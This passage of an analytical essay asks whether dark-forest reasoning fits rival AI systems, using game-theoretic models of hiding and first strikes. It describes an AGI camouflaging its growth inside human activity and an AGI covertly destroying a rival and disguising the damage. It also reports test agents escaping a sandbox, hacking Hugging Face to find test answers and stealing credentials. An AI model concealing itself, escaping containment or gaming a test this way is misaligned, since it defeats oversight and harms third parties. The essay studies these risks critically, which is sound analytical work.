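# Why dark-forest logic may not apply to rival AI systems on Earth

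## The dark-forest argument and its application to AI

The dark-forest argument is that agents who cannot verify each other's intentions should stay hidden and destroy any other agent they detect. The name comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science-fiction writer Liu Cixin, in which the agents are civilizations in space. A few writers have since applied the argument to AI, describing powerful systems with conflicting goals that hide and, in the most pessimistic version, strike first. Whether the argument applies to AI depends on its premises, several of which are about outer space rather than conflict in general.

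### The argument in the novel

Liu's argument is an answer to the Fermi paradox, the mismatch between the apparently high odds of life elsewhere and the lack of any evidence for it. Perhaps civilizations are common, but we detect none because those that revealed themselves were destroyed and the rest are hiding.

Liu (2015), in *The Dark Forest, Prologue*, sets out the argument's starting points in a conversation between two characters. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist, suggests that Luo Ji, an astronomer turned sociology teacher, create a discipline of "cosmic sociology" to study all civilizations as one society. She supposes that there are about as many civilizations as detectable stars. The discipline would rest on two axioms: that "survival is the primary need of civilization", and that civilizations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays constant.

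Ye also explains why such a simple theory might work. From far enough away, every star is a point, and distance filters out the disorder inside each society, so a theorist can treat civilizations like points in geometry. Luo Ji objects that nobody could run surveys or experiments, and Ye accepts that the result will be purely theoretical. Her explanation matters for applying the theory to Earth, because it relies on the distance between agents to justify ignoring what goes on inside them, and rivals on one planet don't have that distance.

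Civilizations compete because they grow while matter is finite. But competition does not necessarily lead to killing, and Ye tells Luo Ji that he will need two more concepts. She names them and leaves him to work out the rest.

Zhang (2024) restates the chain of suspicion in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*: civilization A cannot determine whether B is benevolent or malicious, what B thinks of A, what B thinks A thinks of B, and so on without end. This regress puts even two harmless civilizations in danger from each other. B may have no wish to attack but may be afraid of A, and A has to consider what a frightened B would do. A friendly message would not remove the suspicion, since a hostile civilization would send the same one.

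The possibility of a technological explosion means that a stronger civilization cannot count on staying stronger. If a civilization's technology can leap ahead in less time than a message takes to travel between stars, a neighbour that looks primitive may be superior by the time anyone can check. Discover's *China's Dark Forest Answer to Star Wars Optimism* likens the weaker civilization to a ticking time bomb. Waiting to learn more about a neighbour is therefore risky.

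Luo Ji draws two conclusions. The first, silence, is that an agent does better by hiding than by revealing itself. The second, preemption, is that an agent that has found another does better by striking first. He combines them in the speech that gives the book its title, which describes every civilization as an armed hunter stalking through the trees. When the hunter finds any other life, "there's only one thing he can do: open fire and eliminate them" (quoted in LitCharts' *Dark Forest Theory Term Analysis*). But the two conclusions are separate, and a reason to hide is not automatically a reason to kill. A hunter could keep quiet all his life and never shoot. If nobody could shoot back, he could also shoot everything he sees without keeping quiet.

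In Liu's own plot, two civilizations that have found each other remain at peace for a time. Luo Ji holds off the Trisolarans, the aliens who are about to invade Earth, by threatening to broadcast the position of their world. The broadcast would also reveal Earth's position, and he expects that other civilizations would destroy both worlds. So even in Liu's universe, the case for striking first fails when a strike would also ruin the striker.

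Zhang compares the theory to neorealism, the school of international relations that assumes states seek survival and can never be sure of each other's intentions. She calls it a more extreme version of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Readers in China had applied the argument to Earth well before anyone applied it to AI. Zhang describes a popular online discussion in which the Communist Youth League's official account, with more than 80,000 votes, compared Earth to China and Trisolaris to the United States. She thinks nobody should take one of fiction's most pessimistic pictures of the universe as a guide to social reality. Her warning against treating fiction as an authority is fair, but it leaves open whether the reasoning might fit some particular case.

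The idea is older than Liu's novel. In 1983 the astronomer and novelist David Brin reviewed explanations for the missing aliens in a paper called "The Great Silence", including "deadly probes", machines that copy themselves, spread through the galaxy and wipe out civilizations. Others call this the Berserker hypothesis, after a series of stories that Fred Saberhagen began in 1963. Brin observed that releasing such probes once would be enough to silence the whole galaxy. Greg Bear's 1987 novel *The Forge of God* comes closer to Liu's idea, with its image of an infant whose crying in the woods draws wolves. Berserkers leave the galaxy empty, whereas a dark forest can be full of civilizations that survive by keeping quiet.

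### What makes two AI systems rivals

AI rivals are two or more AI systems, or groups of copies of them, that act on conflicting goals and could harm one another. The definition includes copies because anyone with suitable hardware and a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run a copy. Two companies' chatbots that compete for customers are not rivals in this sense if neither does anything to the other.

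AI systems could get conflicting goals directly from their owners. Two armies, for example, might each deploy a system instructed to defeat the other's. Training could also give a system goals that nobody intended, and there would be no reason to expect two developers' systems to end up with the same ones.

AI systems could come into conflict without any hostility. *A Silent Universe and the Future of AGI* (Dhillon, 2025) takes this argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Almost any goal takes energy and resources to achieve. A system that is switched off achieves nothing, and a system whose goals are rewritten will no longer pursue the old ones. So a sufficiently capable system has reason to keep running and to protect its goals, whatever they are. Two such systems on the same planet may need the same chips and electricity, even if their aims are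 unrelated.

This gives AI a weaker version of something like Liu's axioms. Liu's civilizations put survival before everything else. In Bostrom's argument, survival is a means to an agent's goals, and he says only that agents would care about it "to some degree" under a wide range of conditions. A system could accept its own shutdown if it expects a successor to finish its work. A system also faces little threat from another whose goals overlap heavily with its own, however powerful the other becomes. Conflict between AI systems therefore depends on their goals, which Ye leaves out by viewing civilizations from a great distance.

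### Hiding without striking

*A Dark Forest of ASIs* (February 2025), a four-paragraph post on the venture investor Albert Wenger's blog, Continuations, makes the comparison with Liu directly. An ASI is an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Wenger was arguing against Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose case for a "Manhattan project" to build one took the wartime atomic bomb programme as its model. Wenger draws the opposite lesson from the bomb. In his account, spies leaked its secrets to Russia, and peace held because each of the two powers could then destroy the other. He expects something similar among many ASIs. Each would expect the others to attack if it tried to dominate, so it would stay dark, by which he means that it would not accumulate too many resources. He finds this "somewhat reassuring", but grants that many ASIs might also gang up on humanity.

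Wenger's stated premises are that ASIs would attack a conspicuous rival and that a large store of resources makes a system conspicuous. He also assumes that such attacks would work and that a system could operate at a scale too small to attract notice. He doesn't address sudden growth, which is a gap in the argument. If a modest system can become dominant overnight, its rivals have reason to fear it even while it is modest.

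Combining nuclear deterrence with hiding raises a further problem, because deterrence works on an opponent who knows that you exist and can hit back. A perfectly hidden ASI deters only those who suspect it is there. Wenger describes something closer to good behaviour under observation, in which all the ASIs know that others exist and can see which ones are growing, so none grows too much. That may well be a plausible picture of AI rivals, but it is hardly a dark forest, since it relies on the rivals being able to see each other.

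Dhillon's paper is the most developed of the texts on concealment. The danger it describes comes from aliens, not rival AIs, though its title can suggest otherwise. Dhillon, an independent researcher, published it in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* and calls it a thought experiment, not a forecast. It considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with at least human ability in every area. Such a system cannot rule out that older intelligences are watching Earth, or that they destroy any newcomer that looks like a threat. A fast-growing machine civilization would look more threatening to them than slow, inefficient biological life, which would not seem like a threat at all.

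Dhillon advises the machine to hide among people. It should keep its energy use within what an outside observer would expect of human industry, expand only through human institutions and projects, and avoid sudden leaps that have no human explanation. If humanity collapsed, the machine would lose its cover, so it has a selfish reason to keep humanity going. Dhillon considers whether the machine might do better to announce its peaceful intentions, but argues that watchers could take the announcement for a trick, so it should not gamble on goodwill it cannot verify.

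This is Liu's chain of suspicion, stated openly, but Dhillon uses it to recommend only silence, never an attack on the watchers. Dhillon suggests that camouflage may be a Nash equilibrium for a newcomer, meaning that the newcomer could not gain by abandoning it while the others keep their strategies, but gives no payoffs to check this. The main argument is precautionary. No intelligence, however advanced, could be certain that nobody is watching. Dhillon counts this as a strength, since the reason for caution never expires. It is also a weakness, because nobody can rule out watchers who destroy civilizations for hiding either, and without probabilities there is no way to decide which danger to guard against.

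The camouflage would also be poorly suited to a contest on Earth. Dhillon's machine blends its activity with human activity so that an observer light years away sees a single signal. A rival AI on Earth would be operating within that human activity, perhaps renting computers from the same company.

### Striking unseen

The fullest argument for preemption among AI systems is "The Silent War", a 2025 essay that the pseudonymous A. Nobody posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. A. Nobody argues from cybersecurity and evolution rather than from the novel, but reaches much the same conclusion. On this account, the earliest sign of war between AGIs would be advanced AI systems failing for no apparent reason.

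The attacker would first conceal itself and map all the target's processors, network connections and backup locations. It would wait until it could reach all of them, then strike once, within seconds, using hacked robots, drones or manipulated people against any offline backups. Afterwards it would make the damage look like an ordinary technical failure. According to A. Nobody, the winner would eventually turn on humans, since humans could build another competitor.

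The essay contains almost all of the dark-forest argument: hidden agents, untrustworthy promises, a decisive advantage for whoever gets ahead, and a strike that takes few resources and is final. It lacks the long delays, since events in this war take seconds, so the difficulty of checking on a rival must come from the rival's skill at hiding. The essay also assumes that nobody will punish the attacker, because human investigators, the only ones who could, never realise that a crime took place.

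A. Nobody raises the problem of backups but does not really solve it. The attacker is supposed to wait until it is certain it has accounted for every copy of its rival. But the essay also allows that encrypted copies might lie dormant where no one can detect them, so an attacker that insisted on certainty would wait forever. The essay's fallback is that the winner would suppress surviving copies over a long period. That may be possible, but it would not be the instantaneous and invisible war the essay set out to describe.

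A. Nobody grants that most AGIs might prefer to cooperate, but replies that a single "hunter-killer" would force all the others to strike first as well. Brin could say that one release of deadly probes was enough, because his probes multiply through a galaxy where no one stops them. Among AGIs, however, a known hunter gives the others a reason to defend themselves and perhaps to join forces. They have much less reason to attack each other, since every peaceful system they destroy is one fewer ally against the hunter. One aggressor would lead to a war of all against all only if the others could not tell the hunter from its prey. A. Nobody again asserts, without argument, that intentions are unreadable.

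A. Nobody proposes looking for evidence in AI projects that collapse irreversibly and in weights that someone appears to have corrupted on purpose. This is a weak test because the theory also predicts that a competent attacker leaves no such traces. A. Nobody places the essay "very firmly in the realms of speculation" near the start but calls AGI war "a near certainty" by the end, and nothing in between justifies the change.

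### The premises

Wenger, Dhillon and A. Nobody argue by reasoning and analogy, without data or a worked-out model. Their texts do little to show that the dark-forest argument applies to AI, though they are good evidence that people find the transfer natural. Wenger concludes that it leads to an uneasy peace, Dhillon to a partnership with humanity, and A. Nobody to a massacre. They can differ so widely because the two axioms alone do not imply a dark forest, as changkun shows in *Dark Forest Theory*, a formal reconstruction of the argument. The conclusion also depends on extra premises, and there are six to test against conditions on Earth.

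1. Delay. News between stars takes years to arrive, so whatever one civilization knows about another is out of date.
2. Sudden growth. A weak agent can overtake a strong one before the strong one notices and responds.
3. Invisibility. An agent that wants to hide can do so, and can keep both its existence and its strength from everyone who might attack it.
4. Unreadable intentions. No message, inspection or record of past conduct separates a harmless agent from a hostile one.
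5. Cheap and final strikes. One blow ends the target's ability to act or reply, and costs the striker almost nothing compared with its own destruction.
6. No enforcement. Nobody can work out who struck and make the striker pay for it.

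## Which assumptions produce hiding and which produce striking

Changkun Ou's formal reconstruction lets us work out which premises lead to silence and which lead to preemption. Silence follows from fairly weak assumptions, while preemption depends on how often strikes succeed and how much the attacker loses by striking. The reconstruction is a blog post from April 2026, which Ou heavily revised that September, and it has not been peer reviewed. Ou checked the mathematics with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. This makes mistakes in the algebra unlikely, but it is no evidence that the assumptions are true.

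### Why the two axioms are not enough

Ou takes the survival axiom to mean that a civilization prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it doesn't. The model therefore gives extinction a loss M that is very large compared with anything a civilization could gain. The axiom about growth and finite matter is not part of the mathematics. Ou treats it only as an informal reason to expect more conflict.

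Both axioms can hold without producing a dark forest. Suppose civilizations can verify each other's intentions. A civilization that knows its neighbour won't attack has no reason to strike, and if it knows this about everyone, it has no reason to hide either. Peace can also last if an outside power punishes attackers, or if defences are so good that strikes never work.

Frequent dealings can keep the peace too, because each side can make its restraint depend on the other's. Suppose a round of mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, striking a restrained neighbour is worth 5, and a round of mutual striking is worth 1. Suppose also that each side answers a single strike by striking in every later round. Restraint is then the better policy for a civilization that values the next round at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or half, as much as the present one. Slower replies make each round longer, which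 lowers the present value of the next one. A civilization that discounts the future by 1% a year values something 50 years away at about 60% of its present worth, so it would keep the peace with a neighbour whose replies take 50 years. If replies took 100 years, the figure would be about 37%, and it would strike. The threat of retaliation only works if the victim would survive the first strike and be able to strike back.

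Ou adds five conditions to rule such worlds out. Four are the familiar premises of no enforcement, unreadable intentions, delay and sudden growth. The fifth, first-mover advantage, is a weaker version of the premise that strikes are low-cost and final. It requires only that for some values of strike success and strike cost, a civilization that strikes first has better prospects than one that waits. Ou uses the model to find those values.

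If any one of the five assumptions is dropped, some part of the dark-forest logic can fail. Invisibility enters later, as how much hiding changes the chance of detection, and is not one of the five.

### When striking beats waiting

Suppose two civilizations have located each other and one is deciding whether to strike or wait. Let q be the probability that a strike leaves the target unable to act or retaliate, and suppose it is the same for both sides. Let r be the probability that the other side strikes. Let K be what the striker loses by striking, not counting retaliation.

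A civilization that waits dies only if the other side strikes and the strike succeeds. That has a probability of r times q, so the expected loss from waiting is

rqM.

A civilization that strikes is safe if its strike succeeds. If it fails, which has a probability of 1 − q, the target knows who fired and fires back, and the return strike kills with probability q. Including the cost of the strike, the expected loss from striking is

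(1 − q)qM + K.

Striking is better when it has the smaller expected loss:

(1 − q)qM + K < rqM.

Dividing both sides by qM gives

r > 1 − q + K/(qM).

The right-hand side is the strike threshold. If strikes succeed 95% of the time and cost 0.0005 of M, it comes to 0.05 + 0.0005/0.95, or about 0.05. A civilization with such weapons does better to strike if it sees more than about a 5% chance that the other side will. With less reliable or more expensive weapons, it needs much more reason for fear:

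| Strike success (q) | Threshold if K/M = 0.0005 | Threshold if K/M = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | above 1, so never strike |

However bad extinction is, an arbitrarily small chance of attack doesn't justify striking first, because a failed strike can also end in extinction. M therefore counts against striking as well as against waiting. As M grows, the strike's other drawbacks become negligible by comparison, and the threshold falls toward 1 − q but never below it. With q = 0.7, even a civilization that cares only about survival should wait unless it puts the chance of attack above 30%.

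The loss from striking doesn't depend on r, because Ou assumes that a strike lands before the other side can launch its own. If both sides fire and their strikes cross, neither strike stops the other, so a civilization that is certain the other side will fire gains nothing by firing too.

The same arithmetic gives the amount of enforcement needed to remove the incentive to strike. The attacker already runs a risk of (1 − q)q from the return strike. If an outside power added a further risk of q², the total would be q, which is the risk of waiting for an attack that is certain to come. Striking could then never be better than waiting. For q = 0.95, the added risk would have to be about 90% to restrain a civilization that is sure the other side will attack, but only about 24% to restrain one that puts the chance of attack at 30%.

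Some of the danger comes from civilizations that would strike whatever anyone else did. Ou writes π for the probability that the other side is one of these, and builds it from two parts:

π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ).

Here p is the probability that the other side is hostile now, and γ is the probability that a peaceful civilization becomes a lethal threat before anyone can check on it again. If p is 5% and γ is 10%, π is 14.5%.

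Predictable growth keeps γ small. Suppose a neighbour is expected to reach only a tenth of the strength that would make it dangerous, and the random part of its growth has a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms. Then γ is at most about 5% by Ou's bound.

Adding γ to the probability of attack assumes that a civilization which becomes able to destroy its neighbour also becomes willing to. Ou admits that this is an interpretation of sudden growth, which doesn't itself imply willingness to attack. The assumption is large because a peaceful but fast-growing neighbour can count as an attacker. Anyone who rejects it should use a π closer to p.

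### Why peace and war can both be stable

The remaining civilizations, a share of 1 − π, strike only out of fear, so whether each should strike depends on what it expects the others to do. If none of them strikes, the probability of attack is π, and waiting is right when π is no higher than the threshold. If they all strike, the probability of attack is 1, and striking is right when the threshold is below 1, which requires K to be less than q²M.

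Mutual restraint and mutual striking can both be Nash equilibria under the same assumptions, since in either case no civilization gains by changing its behaviour alone. For example, if q = 0.7, π = 0.1 and the strike cost is negligible, the threshold is 0.3. If everyone else holds back, a civilization faces a 10% chance of attack, which is below the threshold, so it should hold back too. If everyone else strikes, it should also strike.

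Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. Both do better if they hunt the stag together, but a hunter who goes after it alone catches nothing. Similarly, both sides here would prefer mutual restraint, but it is dangerous to be the only one restrained.

An equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either thing. Suppose, then, that a non-hostile civilization strikes half the time. The total probability of attack is

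π + (1 − π)/2 = (1 + π)/2.

Striking is the safer bet if this is above the threshold. If the strike cost is negligible, the threshold is 1 − q, and the condition becomes

q > (1 − π)/2.

With π = 0.1, the boundary is a strike success rate of 0.45. Below that, restraint is the safer choice. Between 0.45 and 0.9, striking is safer, though restraint is still an equilibrium. Above 0.9, the base threat alone is enough to make everyone strike, so restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

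Preemption is the safer choice whenever a strike is more likely to succeed than fail, because the success rate at which it becomes safer is never above one half. Ou's summary, that preemption is safer when strikes "usually succeed", sets the threshold slightly too high.

Ou gives so much weight to a player who thinks the odds are even because of a result that the economists Carlsson and van Damme published in 1993, about players who each observe the payoffs with a small error. Suppose each civilization has a slightly inaccurate estimate of q and strikes if the estimate is above some cutoff. A civilization whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether the other's is higher or lower, so it has to give even odds to the other striking. The cutoff must therefore be the point at which even odds make the civilization indifferent, which is (1 − π)/2. Ou used Lean to check the part of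 the result that this game needs. But the result is about strangers who have only their estimates to go on, and two rivals with a long record of leaving each other alone would probably not think the odds were even.

Others have used risk dominance to study similar decisions. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) reviewed sixteen treatments of whether an agent should strike another it has located. One is a 2018 paper by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, in which war is the risk-dominant equilibrium of a two-player Cold War game. They extend the reasoning to first contact with aliens, but say it "might be premature" to conclude that we should strike first. In another, Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that when each side is unsure what the other will do, peace can last only if it is the risk-dominant equilibrium. Dam also points out that Ou's theorem on striking assumes a known set of players,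 so it leaves out any undetected third party who might respond to a strike.

### How far suspicion spreads

The chain of suspicion is supposed to turn a small initial fear into near certainty. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling called the same mechanism "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

Ou writes the chain as a recurrence, a rule that produces each estimate of the danger from the one before:

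r₀ = π

rₙ₊₁ = π + (1 − π)F(rₙ)

The estimate starts with the civilizations that would strike anyway. Each later step adds the non-hostile ones that would strike out of fear if they believed the previous estimate. F(r) is the share of non-hostile civilizations that would strike if they put the chance of attack at r, so it depends on how their strike thresholds vary.

Before its September revision, Ou's post took the shortcut of setting F(r) equal to r, so that a 20% chance of attack makes 20% of peaceful civilizations strike. The estimate after n steps is then 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ⁺¹, which approaches 1 for any π above zero. With a base threat of 1%, it passes one half after about 70 steps. The post therefore concluded that suspicion always leads to certainty.

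But the shortcut holds only if thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that some peaceful civilizations would strike even when the threat is close to zero. Neither the axioms nor the five conditions imply such a spread. If all civilizations are alike, they have the same threshold, and the chain either stops at once or jumps to certainty. With q = 0.7 and a negligible strike cost, the threshold is 0.3. A base threat of 10% is below the threshold, so nobody strikes out of fear, and the estimate stays at 10% however many times the civilizations repeat the reasoning. With a base threat of 35%, everyone strikes after a single step.

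The chain can also stop partway. Suppose π is 10% and a fifth of peaceful civilizations would strike at a 5% chance of attack, while the rest would wait for 50%. The nervous fifth strike, which raises the estimated chance of attack to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%. That is below the others' threshold, so they don't strike. If 60% of peaceful civilizations were nervous, the same step would raise the estimate to 64%, and everyone else would strike too. The regress is therefore dangerous only if the base threat is already high or enough of the others are quick to strike.

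A peer-reviewed simulation in Kuusela and Roy's *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (2024) gives some support to this. It models a strong civilization and a weaker one that might overtake it, and assumes that a strike by the stronger side always succeeds and lands immediately. When attacking carried no penalty, the strong civilization always attacked. Kuusela and Roy then set the penalty at a tenth of the loss from destruction, mainly to represent moral reluctance.

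With that cost, an extra layer of reasoning about the other side made war less likely. A strong civilization that expected its neighbour to act at random was more likely to attack the surer it was that the neighbour would overtake it. One that treated its neighbour as a rational agent with the same reluctance to attack never attacked, because it could work out that the neighbour, once ahead, would have nothing to gain from attacking.

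Attacks returned when each side thought there was a 50% chance that the other had no such reluctance. The strong civilization then attacked up to about 23% of the time if it was fairly sure the other would overtake it. The weak one hid 30% to 50% of the time, up from almost never. The margin of error on the attack rate is nearly 25 percentage points either way, so no single figure is clearly different from zero. But attacks appeared in all four of the settings where the strong civilization was most confident that the other would overtake it, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Kuusela and Roy tested only two levels of reasoning, whereas the regress in the novel is endless.

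### Why hiding needs less

Before any detection, a civilization has to choose between broadcasting its presence and hiding. Others detect it with probability λ₁ if it broadcasts and λ₀ if it hides. Its risk of extinction is ρ₁ if they detect it and ρ₀ if they don't. Broadcasting brings gains B from contact and cooperation, and hiding brings a loss C.

A civilization that broadcasts has a total extinction risk of λ₁ρ₁ + (1 − λ₁)ρ₀. For one that hides, the total is λ₀ρ₁ + (1 − λ₀)ρ₀. Subtracting one from the other leaves (λ₁ − λ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀), which is the added chance of detection times the added risk once detected. Hiding is better when this extra risk, multiplied by M, is greater than the gains of openness plus the cost of hiding:

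(λ₁ − λ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)M > B + C.

Suppose broadcasting raises a civilization's chance of detection from 1% to 3%, and detection adds 5 percentage points to its risk of extinction. Broadcasting then adds an extinction risk of 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. The civilization should hide unless openness, together with the resources saved by not hiding, is worth at least a thousandth as much as its survival.

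This condition holds if some civilizations are hostile, their strikes sometimes work, and hiding makes detection less likely. It doesn't require the chain of suspicion or reliable strikes. Even if every peaceful civilization holds back, detection brings a risk of at least πq, which is 2% when π = 0.1 and q = 0.2. If strikes failed four times out of five, the forest would still be dark but, in Ou's words, "no longer a hunting ground". Restraint would be the safer choice between two civilizations that have found each other, but the risk of a strike would still be a reason not to be found.

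M also affects the choice between broadcasting and hiding differently from the choice between striking and waiting. Striking and waiting can both lead to extinction, which is why the threshold never falls below 1 − q. When the choice is between broadcasting and hiding, M multiplies only the extra risk from broadcasting, so a large enough M outweighs any gains from contact. The argument that extinction is too terrible to risk therefore supports hiding but gives little reason to strike first.

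Silence can still be the wrong choice. An agent has no reason to hide if hiding makes no difference to detection (λ₁ = λ₀), or if detection brings no added danger. Hiding also makes sense only if M is large compared with B and C, so an agent that gains a great deal from dealing with others, or that doesn't put its own survival above everything else, may reasonably choose to be visible.

Ou shows that hiding becomes more attractive as the number of civilizations grows, since each one is another possible attacker. But the presence of other civilizations makes striking less attractive if they might defend the target or notice who fired. A 2026 paper by Navarro and Pereau, which Dam reviewed, also makes a strong case for silence. In one of their games, staying hidden is better whatever the other side does.

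### What the proofs cannot settle

Ou acknowledges that no proof can show that the model describes the real universe, and that with only one known civilization there is nothing to test it against. Ou also notes that Lean does not check that a theorem matches the English sentence next to it, so a reader who relies on a particular claim has to compare the two. Ou proves that each of the five conditions contributes to the result, but not that they are logically independent.

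Several choices built into the model also cannot be proved. Besides the assumption that a civilization able to destroy its neighbour is willing to do so, Ou lists treating extinction as a single large loss and limiting the main argument to two civilizations. The September correction illustrates the problem. The algebra behind the old claim about suspicion was right, and Ou has since confirmed it in Lean, but an assumption about how strike thresholds vary was wrong.

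### Two simulated forests

Ou also ran two simulations to see whether hiding and striking appear in worlds less tidy than the one in the theorems. In both, signals and strikes travel at the speed of light, a failed strike reveals the attacker to its target, and any strike may expose the attacker to everyone else. Ou ran each setting twelve times, for 3,000 steps each.

One simulation applies natural selection to a hundred civilizations at random locations. Each inherits two traits: whether it broadcasts and whether it strikes whatever it finds. Hostile civilizations strike regardless of their traits. When a civilization dies, a survivor's descendant replaces it. Survivors with more peaceful contacts are more likely to be the parent, and traits mutate in 2% of births.

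With a tenth of civilizations hostile and q = 0.7, broadcasting fell from 70% of civilizations to at most 5% in every run, as the condition for hiding predicts. Striking also fell, to at most 2%, even though 0.7 is well above the risk-dominance boundary of 0.45. That boundary applies to two civilizations that have found each other, but in the simulation, a civilization that found another usually remained unknown to it. Strikes therefore killed mostly civilizations that were no immediate threat, and failed attacks and exposure harmed the strikers more than striking protected them.

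Striking survived only when 30% of civilizations were hostile, strikes succeeded 95% of the time, and only the target could see them. Even then, strikers made up between 15% and 85% of non-hostile civilizations in eleven of the twelve runs, and were a majority in only four. When no civilizations were hostile and there was enough to gain from contact, most kept broadcasting.

In the other simulation, each civilization decides for itself whether to hide and whether to strike. It uses Ou's formulas, adjusted for unequal power, exposure, and cases where only one side has found the other. Civilizations arise at random times and places, start small and grow, and occasionally become five times as powerful in a single step. The more powerful an attacker is relative to its target, the more likely its strike is to succeed. Each civilization starts out believing that a civilization found by others has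 only about a 0.5% chance of being destroyed, and it revises this estimate as it sees strikes happen.

Most surviving civilizations learned to hide. Among those that had lived for at least 100 steps, a median of only 10% were broadcasting. Those in hiding had seen strikes and put the chance of destruction at a median of 13%, while those still broadcasting had kept their original belief. When Ou prevented civilizations from learning, all of them broadcast. Silence may follow from weak assumptions, but an agent must still believe that detection is dangerous.

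Unlike in the selection model, preemption was common, and the victims were mostly the weak. Non-hostile civilizations struck 68% of those they found that were at least five times smaller, 60% of those two to five times smaller, 1% of their peers, and none that were larger. An attack on an equal risks a serious return strike, while an attack on a much weaker civilization is almost sure to succeed and brings only a feeble reply. Overall, a non-hostile civilization struck a median of 36% of the civilizations it found, and Ou varied the settings to see what this depended on:

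| Setting | Median share of finds struck |
|---|---|
| Standard, with K/M = 0.0005 | 36% |
| No hostile civilizations | 37% |
| No sudden jumps in power | 18% |
| 60% chance that a strike exposes the striker to everyone | 14% |
| Civilizations cannot learn | 14% |
| K/M = 0.05 | 1% |

Removing the hostile civilizations made practically no difference. Raising the penalty for striking, K, a hundredfold almost ended preemption, although K was still only a twentieth of M, the loss from extinction. This is because q is close to 1 against a much weaker target, so the 1 − q term in the threshold formula almost disappears and the threshold is little more than K/M. A fear of about 0.05% is therefore enough to justify a strike at the standard K, compared with about 5% at the higher K.

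Ou chose the standard cost and the civilizations' initial beliefs, and acknowledges that preemption in this model depends on attackers losing so little by striking. The 36% is therefore not an estimate of how often real agents would attack. The comparison between settings is more informative because it shows that peaceful agents may attack each other if some are much stronger than others and the strong lose almost nothing by attacking.

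Growth creates those differences in strength. In the standard setting, a median of only 13% of newcomers lived for 100 steps, and about 20 civilizations were alive at any time. When Ou fixed every civilization's power at the same level, nobody struck first, 87% of newcomers survived, and about 160 civilizations were alive at once. They still hid, and a median of 1% of those that had lived for 100 steps were broadcasting.

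## Delay and sudden growth

Delay and sudden growth have to be tested together, because neither is very dangerous alone. Old information about a rival does little harm if the rival has hardly changed since, and fast growth is manageable if others can see it in time to respond. The danger depends on how much a rival can grow before anyone can check on it. Between stars, it could grow by a factor of millions in that time. On Earth the growth is usually much smaller, although an AI system that breaks into other people's computers can grow a lot in a few hours.

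### How far a rival can grow unseen

If a rival's capability doubles every T months and it takes D months to check on it, the rival grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(D/T).

The formula here uses an illustrative doubling time of four months, which is roughly how long AI task horizons took to double in measurements from 2026. A task horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. Task horizons do not measure strategic power, so doubling them does not double a system's chance of winning a fight, which also depends on each side's computers, money, access and defences.

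Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 4.25 light years away. News from there is 4.25 years old when it arrives, and a reply or a strike takes at least as long to get there. A neighbour at Proxima therefore has at least 8.5 years to grow between the events we observe and the arrival of our response. If its capability doubles every four months, that is 25.5 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 47 million. A signal travelling around the Earth at the speed of light takes about 0.13 seconds, in which a rival growing at the same rate gains about one part in a hundred million.

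Steady growth isn't a surprise in itself, since an observer who knew the doubling time could allow for it. The danger comes from uncertainty about growth, which also builds up with delay. In Changkun Ou's model, a civilization's capability after a delay τ is its present capability multiplied by

e^(gτ + ξ),

where g is the expected growth rate and ξ is a random surprise. The probability that a peaceful neighbour becomes dangerous during the delay is at most σ²/c². Here σ² is the variance of the surprise, and c is the gap, in natural logarithms, between the dangerous level and the level the neighbour is expected to reach.

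Ou does not specify how the variance changes with the length of the delay. Suppose that the earlier example, which gave a bound of about 5%, covers one year, and that the variance grows in proportion to the delay. If the neighbour is still expected to end the period at a tenth of the dangerous level, the bound is 40% for a delay of 8.5 years and about 0.1% for a delay of nine days.

The novel makes a stronger claim, that no lead is ever safe. Ou shows that this requires sudden jumps in growth of unlimited size. If the jumps are limited, a civilization that is far enough behind cannot catch up within the delay, however variable its growth is. Ou points out that human technology has never jumped by orders of magnitude in an instant, and that physics may limit the size of any such jump. But we have only one civilization to judge from, so we cannot rule out unlimited jumps.

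### Verification delay

The useful measure of delay on Earth is verification delay, the time between a change in a rival's conduct or capability and the moment another party reliably knows of it. A signal can cross the Earth in a fraction of a second, but verification can take much longer because someone must first notice the change and understand it. For example, a company may not notice an intruder in its network for days, and may then need days more to work out what the intruder did.

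An incident in July 2026 gives an idea of how long the delay might be. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using ExploitGym to test AI agents' hacking ability in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find answers to the test there.

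The agents reached the internet on 8 July. Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the start of the attack to 9 July, when the agents were already gathering what they would use. They were inside Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but the company did not know which model was behind it.

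OpenAI didn't know either. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network, but at first nothing connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face's records of the attack also contained the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

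The same agents and their predecessors had been doing unauthorised things for two months. The table gives separate dates for when each act happened and when people noticed it, understood it and made it public.

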